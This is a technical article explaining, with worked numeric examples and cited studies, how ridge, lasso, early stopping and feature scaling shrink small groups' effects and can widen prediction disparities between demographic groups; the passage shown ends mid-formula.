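# How regularisation can under-fit minority groups and widen group disparities

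## What regularisation does and how a model can under-fit one group

Regularisation is any constraint on training that keeps a machine-learning model simpler than the one that best fits its training data. Practitioners use it because a model that follows its training examples too closely usually predicts new cases worse. A regularised model will normally still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of examples, but it may miss one that appears in only a few dozen. If those few dozen examples all come from one group of people, most of the resulting errors will affect that group. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, warned that "measures to address overfitting can accentuate bias", and knew of no earlier research on the connection.

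### Over-fitting, under-fitting and four restraints

A supervised model learns from examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the known answer, and the training loss is the average loss over the training set. Training adjusts the model's coefficients (in a neural network, its weights) to make that average small. But the loss that matters in use is the loss on new cases. Developers can't calculate this exactly, as the *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains, so they estimate it on examples kept out of training.

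If the training loss is low and the loss on held-out examples is much higher, the model has over-fitted, which means it has learned accidental patterns in the training set. If both losses are high and close together, the model has under-fitted, usually because it is too simple for the pattern in the data. Both losses are averages over everyone, so a model can fit 99% of people well and under-fit the other 1% without raising either average much.

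Regularisation can reduce a model's expected error by lowering its variance, even when it adds bias. Variance is how much the model's predictions would move if it were refitted on freshly collected training sets. Statistical bias is how far the average of those predictions would lie from the best possible prediction. Suppose a true effect is 2 points, and an unregularised estimate of it is right on average but has a variance of 4. Its expected squared error is then 4. Halving every estimate brings the average down to 1, so the squared bias is 1. It also cuts the variance to a quarter, from 4 to 1, so the expected squared error falls to 2. If the true effect is 10 points, however, halving leaves a squared bias of 25, and the expected squared error rises from 4 to 26.

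Four restraints on models recur in the research on small groups. An L2 penalty adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty; in linear regression this is called ridge. An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients and can set some of them to exactly zero; in linear regression this is called the lasso. Early stopping ends training before the training loss reaches its minimum, typically once the error on held-out data stops improving. Limited capacity narrows the patterns a model can represent, for example by capping the number of leaves on a decision tree or weights in a neural network.

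A capacity limit rules some solutions out, while a penalty only discourages them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes this as the difference between hard restrictions and soft preferences. His example is a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of the term. On both small and large datasets, it did as well as or better than a simple quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, because it used the complicated terms only when the data required them. This suggests that enough evidence from a small group can outweigh a fixed penalty. However, a tree that has used all its permitted leaves on larger groups will probably still leave the small group out if the whole dataset doubles.

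Many large neural networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes that L2 penalties of the usual strength do not stop them from doing so. When such a penalty helps, it may work by favouring some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

### Why the size of a group matters

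Ordinary training minimises the mean loss over all examples. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM); average-loss training is a plainer one. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write out what the average contains. If γ_g is the share of the population in group g and R_g is that group's expected loss, the overall expected loss is

R = Σ γ_g · R_g.

A group therefore counts towards the average loss in proportion to its size. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a change that cuts its loss by 50 units and adds one unit to everyone else's makes the average worse, since 0.01 × 50 is 0.5 and 0.99 × 1 is 0.99. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) call the usual result, high accuracy overall and low accuracy for a minority, representation disparity.

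A group's small weight in the average loss does not harm it by itself. If a model is flexible enough to fit every group at once, minimising the average loss also minimises each group's loss, whatever the weights. A small weight does harm only when the groups conflict, and regularisation can create such a conflict. A penalty adds the same amount to the training objective for a coefficient of a given size whether that coefficient improves predictions for 9,000 people or for 90, but the resulting reduction in total loss grows with the number of people. Coefficients that help few people therefore shrink the most.

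A small group also does not suffer if its pattern is the same as everyone else's. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models on 11 datasets of equal size, varying the share of one subgroup from 0% to 100%. They repeated this for many ways of dividing chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured digits into subgroups. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the further training had included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training had included none from that source. A subgroup's scarcity in the original training data did not reliably predict whether leaving it out of the further training would reduce accuracy. The distance between the two subgroups in the model's internal representations was a better predictor. The effect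 on a group therefore depends on whether the model has to learn something separate for it, as well as on the group's size.

### Bias, variance and noise, group by group

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, applied the split into bias and variance to each group separately. For a group a, averaged over possible training sets,

error_a = noise_a + bias_a + variance_a,

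where bias_a stands for the squared bias if the error is a squared error. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available inputs. The gap between two groups is then the difference in their noise, plus the difference in their bias, plus the difference in their variance. Stronger regularisation normally raises the bias and lowers the variance. It leaves the noise alone.

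Noise can account for much of the gap in error rates between groups. The Adult dataset is a standard collection of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Using one of their methods, Chen and colleagues estimated the irreducible error in this dataset, which comes from noise, at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. If those estimates are right, changing the penalty strength can equalise the two error rates only by making predictions for women worse than they need to be. Sample size also affects the gap. On the same data, the difference between men and women in the rate of missed high earners fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 records to 10,000.

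A small group can have high error from either variance or bias. Under weak regularisation, its few examples give unstable estimates, so variance is high, while strong regularisation raises bias by making the model drop whatever is particular to the group. Which effect is larger depends on how different the group is and how noisy its data are, but the same penalty strength applies to every group. Regularisation could therefore widen or narrow a gap between groups, so Chen and colleagues are right to say only that standard regularisation "is not guaranteed to improve or preserve fairness".

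In classification, when error is measured by counting wrong answers, Chen and colleagues' variance term changes sign wherever the model's typical answer is wrong. Variance then reduces error, because some of the fitted models depart from the typical answer and get the right one. Regularisation that makes predictions more stable will therefore increase errors in these cases. This is likely to happen in a minority group whose pattern the typical model misses.

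Noise and bias are hard to measure in practice because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, both are defined against a best possible classifier that experimenters rarely have. Comparing two models on the same group avoids part of this problem. For squared error, both models have the same noise, which cancels when their errors are subtracted, so an experiment that changes only the penalty strength can still reveal a change in bias.

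### Four kinds of rarity

Discussions of "the minority" often fail to distinguish between a small demographic group, a rare class (one of the answers the model can give), a rare combination of group and label, and a rare feature. In the Adult data, women are a demographic group that makes up 33% of the records, while incomes above $50,000 are a class that makes up 24%. Women with incomes above $50,000 are a combination of group and label, and make up only 4% by Cunningham and Delany's count.

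A combination of traits can be very rare even when neither trait is rare. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs on which researchers train models to recognise blond hair. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), it consists of 44% non-blond women, 41% non-blond men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men. Men make up 42% of the images and blond people 15%, but *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports only 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images.

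A rare feature is an input that is zero or absent in nearly every example, such as an unusual word in a collection of texts. The examples that contain it may come from every demographic group and every class. Penalties act on coefficients, so they directly affect those of rare features. They harm a demographic group only to the extent that the model needs those coefficients to predict that group well.

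In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish three problems: scarce attributes, scarce classes and spurious correlations (associations between attribute and label that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere). They trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found that existing methods improved results for some of these problems but not others.

### Measures of disparity

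The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups. It is easy to read but can mislead, because it counts all kinds of error together. When Chen and colleagues trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on the Adult data, its error rate was about 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, so judged by accuracy it favoured women. Yet it missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. Among managers and executives, it missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men.

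Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Researchers usually define the groups by combining an attribute with a label, so in CelebA blond men are one group.

The underestimation score, introduced by Cunningham and Delany, is the rate of positive predictions for a group divided by the group's true rate of positives. If 10% of a group repay a loan and the model predicts repayment for 8%, the score is 0.8. A score below 1 means the model predicts too few positives for the group. The score does not measure whether individual predictions are correct, so a model that makes many mistakes can still score 1 if its false positives offset its missed positives. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021) add in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* that a score of 1 does not rule out bias against the group, since the true rates may reflect past discrimination.

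Bias amplification means that a model shows a larger group disparity than some baseline. Authors differ on the baseline, but most use the data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of students' responses, tests whether the gap in high-score rates between English language learners and other students is wider in the model's predictions than in the labelled data. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) use a related measure in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* and stress that a model with zero amplification is just as biased as its data.

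*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares one shared model with separate models for each group. It divides the gap in test error between groups under the shared model by the gap under the separate models, and defines amplification as a ratio above 1. This ratio can miss under-fitting. In the paper's ridge regressions, very strong regularisation brought the ratio close to 1, as expected, since shared and separate models make nearly the same predictions, however poor, once a penalty has pushed every coefficient towards zero. These measures can also conflict, so a claim that regularisation widened "the gap" is unclear unless its author specifies which gap.

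### A running example

A hypothetical population of 10,000 people includes a minority of 100, or 1%. The minority's true average outcome is 10 points above the majority's, and individuals vary around their own group's average. A 1% share is realistic. In the datasets that Yang and colleagues assembled, the smallest group made up 0.9% of CelebA, 0.7% of a collection of online comments and 0.2% of one set of chest X-rays.

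A single model serves everyone:

prediction = a + b·z,

where z is 1 for members of the minority and 0 for everyone else. The intercept a sets the general level, and b, the minority term, is the extra amount that the model adds for the minority. The loss is half the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on b. The intercept carries no penalty, which is the usual practice. With plenty of data and no penalty, a would settle at the majority's average and b at about 10.

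At the other extreme, a penalty could remove the minority term altogether. The intercept would then settle at the average of all 10,000 people, so predictions would be, on average, 0.1 points too high for the majority and 9.9 points too low for the minority. Mean squared error would rise by 98 for the minority, 0.01 for the majority and 0.99 for the whole population. If individual outcomes had a variance of 100 within each group, a developer who looked only at the overall error would see it rise from 100 to about 101.

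## L2 and L1 penalties: why rare signals are shrunk most

In the running example, removing the minority term from the model left predictions for the minority 9.9 points too low on average. An L2 penalty keeps the term but shrinks it, and the smaller the minority, the more the term shrinks. An L1 penalty also shrinks the term, and removes it if the minority is small enough.

### The L2 penalty

Ordinary least squares becomes unstable when the features are highly correlated or when there are nearly as many features as examples. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents ridge regression as a remedy. The ridge penalty biases some coefficients more than others.

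In the running example, ridge regression chooses a and b to minimise

½ Σ (y_i − a − b·z_i)² + (λ/2)·b²,

where y_i is the outcome of person i. The intercept carries no penalty, so for any value of b, the best a makes the average prediction equal the average outcome ȳ. That gives a = ȳ − q·b, where q is the minority share. Substituting this into the loss replaces z_i with z_i − q, which is 1 − q for each minority member and −q for everyone else. The squares of these numbers add up to

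n·q·(1 − q)² + n·(1 − q)·q² = n·q·(1 − q) = m.

This m is the effective size, the amount of data that bears on the difference between the minority and the rest. Let d be the difference between the two groups' average outcomes in the training data. Apart from a constant, the objective is then

½·m·(b − d)² + ½·λ·b².

Its derivative, m·(b − d) + λ·b, equals zero when

b = s·d, where s = m/(m + λ).

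The shrinkage factor s is the fraction of the effect that remains after shrinkage. With n = 10,000 and q = 0.01, m is 99. If λ is 100, s is 99/199, or about 0.50, so the model learns a difference of about 5 points instead of 10. A pattern that half the people share has m = 2,500 and keeps 2,500/2,600 of its effect, or 96%. For a rare group, m is almost the same as the number of members, so an unscaled 0/1 term for a group with λ members keeps about half of its effect.

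Treating the penalty as made-up data also explains why the split is so uneven. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, shows that ridge gives the same answer as ordinary least squares on centred data with one made-up data point added for each feature. Each point lies at a distance of √λ along its feature's axis and has an outcome of zero. In the running example, this point counts as 100 units of evidence that the minority is no different from everyone else, against 99 units of real evidence that it differs. For a pattern that half the people share, there are 2,500 units of real evidence against the same 100.

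Hastie also gives a Bayesian interpretation, in which λ equals the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the effects the modeller expects. If individual outcomes have a variance of 100 within each group, setting λ = 100 means expecting effects of about 1 point in either direction. That may be sensible for most features, but it is badly wrong for a group that differs by 10 points, and data from 100 people is not enough to correct it.

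### Who bears the error

When the penalty shrinks b, the intercept rises slightly to keep the average prediction right. The minority's predictions are therefore too low by

(1 − q)·(1 − s)·d,

and the majority's are too high by

q·(1 − s)·d.

With λ = 100, these errors are about 5 points for the minority and 0.05 points for the majority. The ratio between them is (1 − q)/q, or 99 to 1. This ratio does not depend on λ, so a stronger penalty increases both errors by the same factor.

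Mean squared error rises by about 25 for the minority and by 0.0025 for the majority. For the whole population, it rises only from 100 to 100.25. These figures assume that the difference in the training data exactly matches the true difference. Real estimates are noisy, and shrinkage can lower the minority's error if the true difference is small compared with the noise.

The direction of the error does not depend on which group is coded 1. If z were 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, b would change sign and the intercept would adjust, but every prediction would stay the same. Either way, the penalty pulls the two groups' predictions towards a common level, which is very close to the majority's average because the majority makes up 99% of the people.

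### The residual condition

A residual is the actual outcome minus the prediction. At the best-fitting coefficients, the derivative of the objective with respect to each coefficient is zero. For the intercept, this means that all the residuals sum to zero. For the minority term, it means that

sum of the minority's residuals = λ·b.

This is a special case of what Hastie calls the score equation. For any feature in a ridge regression, the residuals multiplied by that feature's values sum to λ times its coefficient. Since z is 1 for the minority and 0 for everyone else, this sum includes only the minority's residuals. In the running example, the 100 minority residuals average 4.975, so they sum to 497.5, which equals λ times the coefficient b, also 4.975. The majority's residuals sum to −497.5, but they average only about −0.05 because there are 9,900 of them.

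The condition holds however many other features the model contains, as long as it includes the minority term. Without a penalty, the group's residuals sum to zero, so its average prediction on the training data is correct. With a penalty, its average prediction is wrong by λ·b divided by the number of members. An auditor who knows λ, the coefficient b and the group's size can calculate this average error without seeing individual records. Even a coefficient of zero, which makes the average error zero, should not reassure the auditor, because another feature may be a proxy for the minority term, or differences in the group's other features may cancel out its true difference.

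The same condition holds for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Each residual is the actual answer (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability, so λ·b is the number of actual positives in the minority minus the sum of the minority's predicted probabilities.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 minority members and 10% of the majority have a positive outcome. Without a penalty, b is 2.60 on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses. With λ = 10, it falls to about 1.84. The predicted probability then falls from 60% to about 42% for a minority member and rises from 10% to 10.2% for a majority member. The model predicts 41.6 positives in the minority, which is 18.4 too few, and this shortfall equals λ·b.

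If the developer applies a 50% cut-off to these probabilities, the unpenalised model predicts a positive for every minority member and the penalised model predicts a positive for none. The underestimation score drops from 1.67 to 0. The case is extreme because every member of a group has the same predicted probability, but it shows how moderate shrinkage can reverse decisions for a whole group. If the minority had a lower positive rate than the majority, b would be negative and the penalised model's probabilities for the minority would be too high.

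### The L1 penalty

Replacing the L2 penalty with an L1 penalty changes the objective to

½·m·(b − d)² + λ·|b|.

For a positive difference d, the derivative at any positive b is m·(b − d) + λ, which equals zero at b = d − λ/m if that value is positive. If d is smaller than λ/m, any positive b gives a worse objective value than b = 0, so the lasso sets the coefficient to exactly zero. Negative differences work the same way with the signs reversed.

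The lasso therefore subtracts a fixed amount, λ/m, from every effect with the same m. At λ = 500, it shrinks the minority's effect by 500/99, or 5.05 points, from 10 to 4.95. It shrinks the effect of a pattern that half the people share by only 0.2 points, to 9.8. As long as the minority term stays nonzero, the minority's residuals sum to λ. With 100 members and λ = 500, their predictions are 5 points too low on average, while the majority's are 0.05 points too high.

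The table shows what happens to a 10-point effect in a population of 10,000 as the group that has it grows.

| Group's share | Members | Effective size (m) | Effect left by ridge, λ = 100 | Effect left by the lasso, λ = 500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
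| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Halving the minority from 100 people to 50 reduces the lasso's estimate from 4.9 points to zero. Ridge never reduces an effect exactly to zero in a linear model, although an L2 penalty can act more like an L1 penalty in a deep network.

The two penalties also treat large and small effects differently. For the 1% minority, ridge with λ = 100 halves every difference, so 5 points become 2.5 and 50 become 25. The lasso with λ = 500 reduces the 5-point difference to zero but leaves about 45 of the 50 points. A small group may therefore do better under the lasso if its pattern is very unusual, and under ridge if it is moderately unusual.

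### How scaling changes the penalty

These results are for a 0/1 feature that has not been normalised. Developers often normalise features first by subtracting a typical value from each and dividing by a measure of its spread. The subtraction makes no difference here because the intercept absorbs it, but the division changes the penalty. If a developer divides z by c, the coefficient must be multiplied by c to produce the same predictions. In terms of the original b, ridge then adds (λ/2)·c²·b² and the lasso adds λ·c·|b|. Since c is small for a rare feature, dividing by it reduces the penalty.

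Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, worked out the consequences for 0/1 features. The variance of such a feature is q·(1 − q), and its standard deviation is the square root of that. In ridge regression, dividing by the standard deviation changes the shrinkage factor to

s = n/(n + λ),

which no longer depends on q. In the lasso, the same scaling reduces the dependence on q but does not remove it. Dividing by the variance does remove it, because every effect then loses λ/n.

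The same λ has a different strength under each scaling, so we adjust λ to make the comparison fair. The next table uses λ values of 100, 400 and 1,600 for ridge, and 500, 1,000 and 2,000 for the lasso. With these values, a 10-point effect that half the people share shrinks by the same amount under every scaling.

| Divide the feature by | Ridge, 50% share | Ridge, 1% share | Lasso, 50% share | Lasso, 1% share |
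|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 9.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Standard deviation | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Variance | 9.6 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Variance scaling goes too far for ridge, since it penalises the rare pattern less than the common one.

The elastic net combines the two penalties, and no choice of c makes its shrinkage independent of prevalence, because the L1 part requires c to be proportional to the variance and the L2 part requires c² to be. Larsson and Wallin instead leave the features unscaled and multiply each feature's L1 and L2 penalties by its variance.

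Common practice does not follow these rules. According to Larsson and Wallin, many lasso packages, including the popular R package glmnet, divide by the standard deviation by default. When data are mostly zeros, developers often leave 0/1 features unscaled to avoid filling in the zeros. Larsson and Wallin conclude that the bias is probably widespread and may already have affected published analyses. It seems likely that coefficient sizes were affected, but whether a particular group was harmed depends on whether its predictions relied on those coefficients.

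A minority may also differ in how some other feature relates to the outcome. To learn this, a linear model needs an interaction, a feature made by multiplying two others. If the two features are unrelated and the developer centres each first, the variance of their product is the product of their variances. Suppose half the population are women and the minority makes up 1% of each sex. An effect specific to minority women then has an effective size of 10,000 × 0.25 × 0.0099, or about 25. Unscaled ridge with λ = 100 keeps 20% of it, compared with 50% of the minority's general effect. Ridge can therefore shrink an effect specific to people who belong to two groups more than it shrinks the general effect of either group.

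Larsson and Wallin tested ways to scale the interaction between a binary and a continuous feature in the lasso. The usual approach, dividing the product of the two features by its own standard deviation, worked only when the binary feature was close to evenly split. Otherwise it generally shrank the interaction too much. Dividing by the binary feature's variance times the continuous feature's standard deviation, up to a constant, gave the right estimate.

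### What the simulations found

In one simulation, Larsson and Wallin fitted a lasso to 500 observations of 1,000 binary features, 20 of which had real effects. All 20 effects had the same true size, but the features ranged from an even split to one in which only five observations differed from the rest. Without scaling, the estimate for that last feature was consistently zero. Scaling made the rare features easier to find, but their estimates varied more from run to run.

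Even with 100,000 observations, the unscaled lasso missed all ten real effects of size 2 in an experiment where the features had a 99-to-1 split. The penalty λ was 10,000 and the effective size m was 990, so any effect smaller than λ/m, or about 10.1, would be shrunk to zero. Variance scaling recovered more of the real effects but also selected more features that had no effect.

Results on real data were less uniform. λ was chosen separately for each scaling by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-out parts of the data. On the w1a dataset, the five largest coefficients with standard-deviation scaling were between 1.4 and 1.8. When the features were scaled from −1 to 1 instead, two of those five coefficients were zero and the largest of the other three was 0.78. On a1a, which comes from the Adult census data, the corresponding coefficients were at least as large without standard-deviation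 scaling as with it. Scaling redistributes the penalty between features, so some coefficients grow while others shrink.

No single scaling always gave the best predictions. In simulations with 300 observations, leaving the features unscaled did better when they were evenly split, while dividing by the standard deviation or variance did better when the split was extreme. On the real datasets, variance scaling generally predicted poorly, and choosing the amount of scaling by cross-validation gave the lowest error on most of them. These were errors over whole test sets, so they do not show which scaling was best for a particular group.

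### The price in variance

Reducing the penalty on a rare feature preserves more of its effect but also more of its noise. Larsson and Wallin proved this by letting the share of the rare value approach zero. Without scaling, the estimate's mean and variance both approach zero, so every training set gives nearly the same wrong answer. With standard-deviation scaling, ridge keeps the fraction n/(n + λ) of the effect on average, but the estimate's variance grows without limit. With variance scaling, the lasso's average estimate approaches the true effect, but the variance again grows without limit.

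For the 1% minority, scaling adds a modest amount of noise to the estimate. If individual outcomes have a variance of 100 within each group, the unpenalised estimate of the minority's difference has a standard deviation of about 1 point. Unscaled ridge halves this to 0.5. Scaling raises it to 0.97 but cuts the average shortfall in b from 5 points to 0.4.

For a group of four people, the unpenalised estimate has a standard deviation of 5 points, and scaled ridge reduces that only to 4.8. The unscaled ridge estimate varies little from sample to sample, but it keeps just 4% of the effect. Scaled ridge is still better if the true difference is 10 points, but unscaled ridge will usually be closer if the difference is 2 points.

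The lasso can also select effects that do not exist. Larsson and Wallin give a formula for the probability that it keeps a feature. In the running example, with variance scaling and λ = 2,000, the formula gives an 84% chance that a 1% minority with no true difference will receive a non-zero coefficient, compared with 32% for a group that makes up half the population. Without scaling and with λ = 500, the lasso would almost never make this mistake for the minority, but it would also remove a real 5-point difference in about half of training sets. The right balance depends on the noise, which developers rarely know, so Larsson and Wallin suggest tuning the scaling along with λ.

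### Correlated features and proxies

So far each feature has been considered on its own, but features in real data overlap. Hastie shows that ridge then works on principal components, uncorrelated combinations of the features that account for successively smaller amounts of the variation in the data. If the squared values along one of these directions sum to v, the fit along it keeps the fraction

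v/(v + λ).

This is the earlier formula with v in place of m. Ridge shrinks low-variance directions most. A direction that separates a small minority from everyone else often has low variance, because nearly all the data have the same value along it.

Larsson and Wallin also proved their main results by assuming that features are uncorrelated, which they acknowledge is rarely true of real data. They give two reasons to think this assumption does little harm. Under the conditions they studied, a binary feature's correlation with another feature tends to zero as the split between the binary feature's two values becomes more uneven. And in a lasso experiment with 10,000 observations, correlations of 0.4 and 0.6 did not weaken the effect of prevalence and, if anything, strengthened it.

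Correlation between features can still change which people the error affects. Ridge tends to spread an effect across correlated features, so part of the minority's signal may end up in a proxy, which is a feature, such as a postcode or a first language, that is more common in one group than in another.

Suppose that 80 of the 100 minority members and 120 of the 9,900 majority members live in a certain district. The district itself has no effect on the outcome. With λ = 100 and both features in the model, ridge gives the minority term a coefficient of 4.4 and the district a coefficient of 1.5. The average error for the minority falls from about 5.0 points to 4.4, but not everyone gains:

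| People | Number | Average error without the district | Average error with the district |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minority, in the district | 80 | 5.0 too low | 4.1 too low |
| Minority, elsewhere | 20 | 5.0 too low | 5.6 too low |
| Majority, in the district | 120 | 0.05 too high | 1.5 too high |
| Majority, elsewhere | 9,780 | 0.05 too high | 0.03 too high |

The proxy helps the minority members who have it and harms those who don't. It also harms majority members who live among the minority. Comparing the two groups' average errors would show only an improvement.

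The lasso tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. In this example, with λ = 500, it would give the district a coefficient of zero and leave the minority term at 4.95, as if the district were not in the data.

Many models leave out group membership because the developer does not have it or is not allowed to use it. If the district were the only feature, the minority's predictions would be 6.8 points too low on average even without a penalty. Ridge with λ = 100 would increase this error to about 7.8 points. Only about 1 point would come from regularisation, and the rest from the missing group information. The residual condition would apply to residents of the district, so we could infer little from it about the minority specifically.

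Duplicating a feature weakens the penalty on its effect. Hastie notes that ridge gives identical features identical coefficients. With two copies of the minority term, each coefficient would be half of the total effect. Since the penalty squares each half separately, it would be half as large as the penalty on a single coefficient with the same total. The estimated difference would then be 99/149 of the true difference, or 66%, instead of 50%. The same happens if a developer gives the minority and the majority a penalised column each, in addition to the intercept, so the way groups are coded can change how much a group's effect is shrunk.

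### Summed and averaged loss

The value of λ is meaningful only within a specific formula, and software packages use different formulas, which can easily cause confusion. For example, the documentation pages for scikit-learn's *Ridge* and scikit-learn's *Lasso*, two models in a widely used Python library, show that both models have a penalty strength named alpha, with a default of 1.0.

The ridge model adds up the squared errors, and its alpha is the same as λ here. The lasso model divides the sum of squared errors by twice the number of examples, n, so its alpha must be multiplied by n to give λ. With 10,000 people, λ = 500 corresponds to a lasso alpha of 0.05. With an alpha of 1.0, the default for both models, ridge would keep 99% of the minority's effect. The lasso would set to zero any effect smaller than 101 points for the minority, or 4 points for a pattern that half the people share.

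The convention also determines whether more data will help. If the loss is a sum and λ stays fixed, doubling the population to 20,000 doubles m, and ridge keeps 66% of the minority's effect instead of 50%. If the loss is an average and alpha stays fixed, λ grows in step with the data. The lasso then subtracts

alpha/(q·(1 − q))

from each effect, whatever the size of the dataset. A thousand minority members in a population of 100,000 would lose just as much as a hundred in a population of 10,000. A developer who collects more data without retuning alpha will get a steadier estimate for the minority, with the same bias as before.

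Research papers vary in the same way. Subramonian and colleagues, for example, average the squared errors, so their λ has to be multiplied by n to compare it with the values used here. They found that a penalty's effect on group gaps also depends on the size of the model. In scikit-learn's logistic regression, the setting C is an inverse penalty, so raising it weakens the regularisation.

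## Early stopping: why the majority's patterns are learned first

Early stopping shrinks the minority's effect much as ridge does, though it adds no penalty to the loss. A model takes longer to learn a pattern that fewer people share, so a developer who ends training when the average error levels off may end it before the model has learned much about a small group.

### Learning speed and group size

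Gradient descent trains a model in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes with each coefficient, and moves each coefficient in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to that steepness.

Suppose the developer in the running example centres z by subtracting q, starts with b at zero and uses no penalty. Centring lets the model learn the intercept and the minority term independently. The part of the loss that depends on b is again ½·m·(b − d)². If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, b changes at the rate

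db/dt = m·(d − b),

where the training time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The solution is

b = (1 − e^(−m·t))·d.

After time t, the model has therefore learned a fraction 1 − e^(−m·t) of the effect. At t = 0.01, it has learned about 63% of the effect for the 1% minority, where m is 99, and practically all of it for a pattern that half the people share, where m is 2,500.

| Group's share | Learned by t = 0.002 | Learned by t = 0.01 | Kept by ridge, λ = 100 | Time to learn 99% |
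|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 9% | 0.46 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 50% | 0.047 |
| 10% | 83% | 100% | 90% | 0.0051 |
| 50% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 0.0018 |

The overall error barely reflects how far the minority is behind. At t = 0.002, predictions for the minority are still 8.1 points too low on average, but if individual outcomes have a variance of 100, this raises the overall mean squared error only from 100 to 100.67. A stopping rule that required a further improvement of 1% would end training here.

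Larger steps do not solve the problem. All 10,000 people contribute to the intercept's gradient, so its curvature (how quickly the gradient changes as the coefficient moves) is 10,000. Any step size above 2/10,000 makes the intercept overshoot by more each time. The most widely shared pattern therefore limits how fast the model can learn all the others.

Neural-network software usually averages the loss instead of summing it. The speed then depends on q·(1 − q) instead of m, so a dataset ten times as large with the same minority share needs the same number of steps at the same step size.

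### How early stopping compares with ridge

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared continuous gradient descent stopped at time t with ridge regression at λ = 1/t. At these matched settings, early stopping leaves a fraction e^(−m·t) of an effect unlearned and ridge leaves 1/(1 + m·t), so early stopping shrinks every effect with m > 0 less than ridge does.

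Ali and colleagues proved that the risk of early stopping, meaning the expected squared error of its coefficients, is at most 1.69 times that of the matched ridge regression. This is because its squared bias is never larger than ridge's and its variance is at most 1.69 times as large. Their proof compares the two methods one direction in the data at a time, so the bound also holds for the minority's effect on its own. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 features, the lowest risk for early stopping was 0.4% above the lowest for ridge.

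They also showed that early stopping is exactly equivalent to a ridge regression with a different penalty for each direction. In the notation used here, the penalty on an effect is

m/(e^(m·t) − 1).

At t = 0.01, this penalty is about 58 for the minority term and practically zero for a pattern that half the people share. Ordinary ridge applies a penalty of 100 to both.

Instead of setting λ = 1/t, we can also reasonably match the two methods by how much of a common pattern they learn. Ridge with λ = 100 keeps 96% of a pattern that half the people share and 50% of the minority's effect. Gradient descent reaches 96% of the shared pattern at about t = 0.0013, when it has learned only 12% of the minority's effect. A developer who stops as soon as the common patterns look right may therefore harm the minority more than one who uses a ridge penalty.

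### Stereotypical and representative predictors

Neural networks do not follow such a simple formula. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, studied a much broader class of models by splitting the loss into two parts:

L = L₁ + L₀.

L₁ is the sum of the majority's losses and L₀ the sum of the minority's, both divided by the total number of examples. A model that minimises L₁ alone is a "stereotypical" predictor, because it ignores the minority. A model that minimises L is a "representative" predictor. (Strictly, the definitions cover every point where the gradient is zero.)

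Let τ be an upper limit on the gradient and curvature of L₀, and δ a lower limit on the curvature of L₁ near the points where its gradient is zero. Their first theorem shows that if τ is small enough, each stereotypical predictor has exactly one matching representative predictor, and the parameters of the two differ by at most 4τ/δ. The gradients between the two predictors are tiny, so training can slow almost to a halt near the stereotypical predictor and look as though it has finished.

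The theorem requires the majority's data to determine every parameter. This condition fails in the running example, where z is 0 for everyone in the majority, so their data contain no information about b. Large networks also tend to have directions in which the loss is flat. Bachoc and colleagues point out that adding a small quadratic penalty almost always removes degenerate points of this kind. However, their main experiments used no weight decay, so the theorem offers an explanation for those results but does not guarantee them.

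Bachoc and colleagues next define a majority-training zone as the set of parameter settings at which a small gradient step on the total loss also reduces the majority's loss. They prove that, within the region they study, this zone covers everything except small balls of radius 2τ/δ around the stereotypical predictors. A step in the zone may also reduce the minority's loss, but it is not guaranteed to. In linear regression, the region where such steps fail to reduce the minority's loss can also be large. A step that does not reduce the majority's loss cannot increase the minority's loss.

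They also derived a lower limit on the extra training time. Suppose that training passes through a stereotypical predictor on its way to the representative one. Closing all but a fraction ε of the remaining distance takes at least

(1/Λ)·ln(1/ε),

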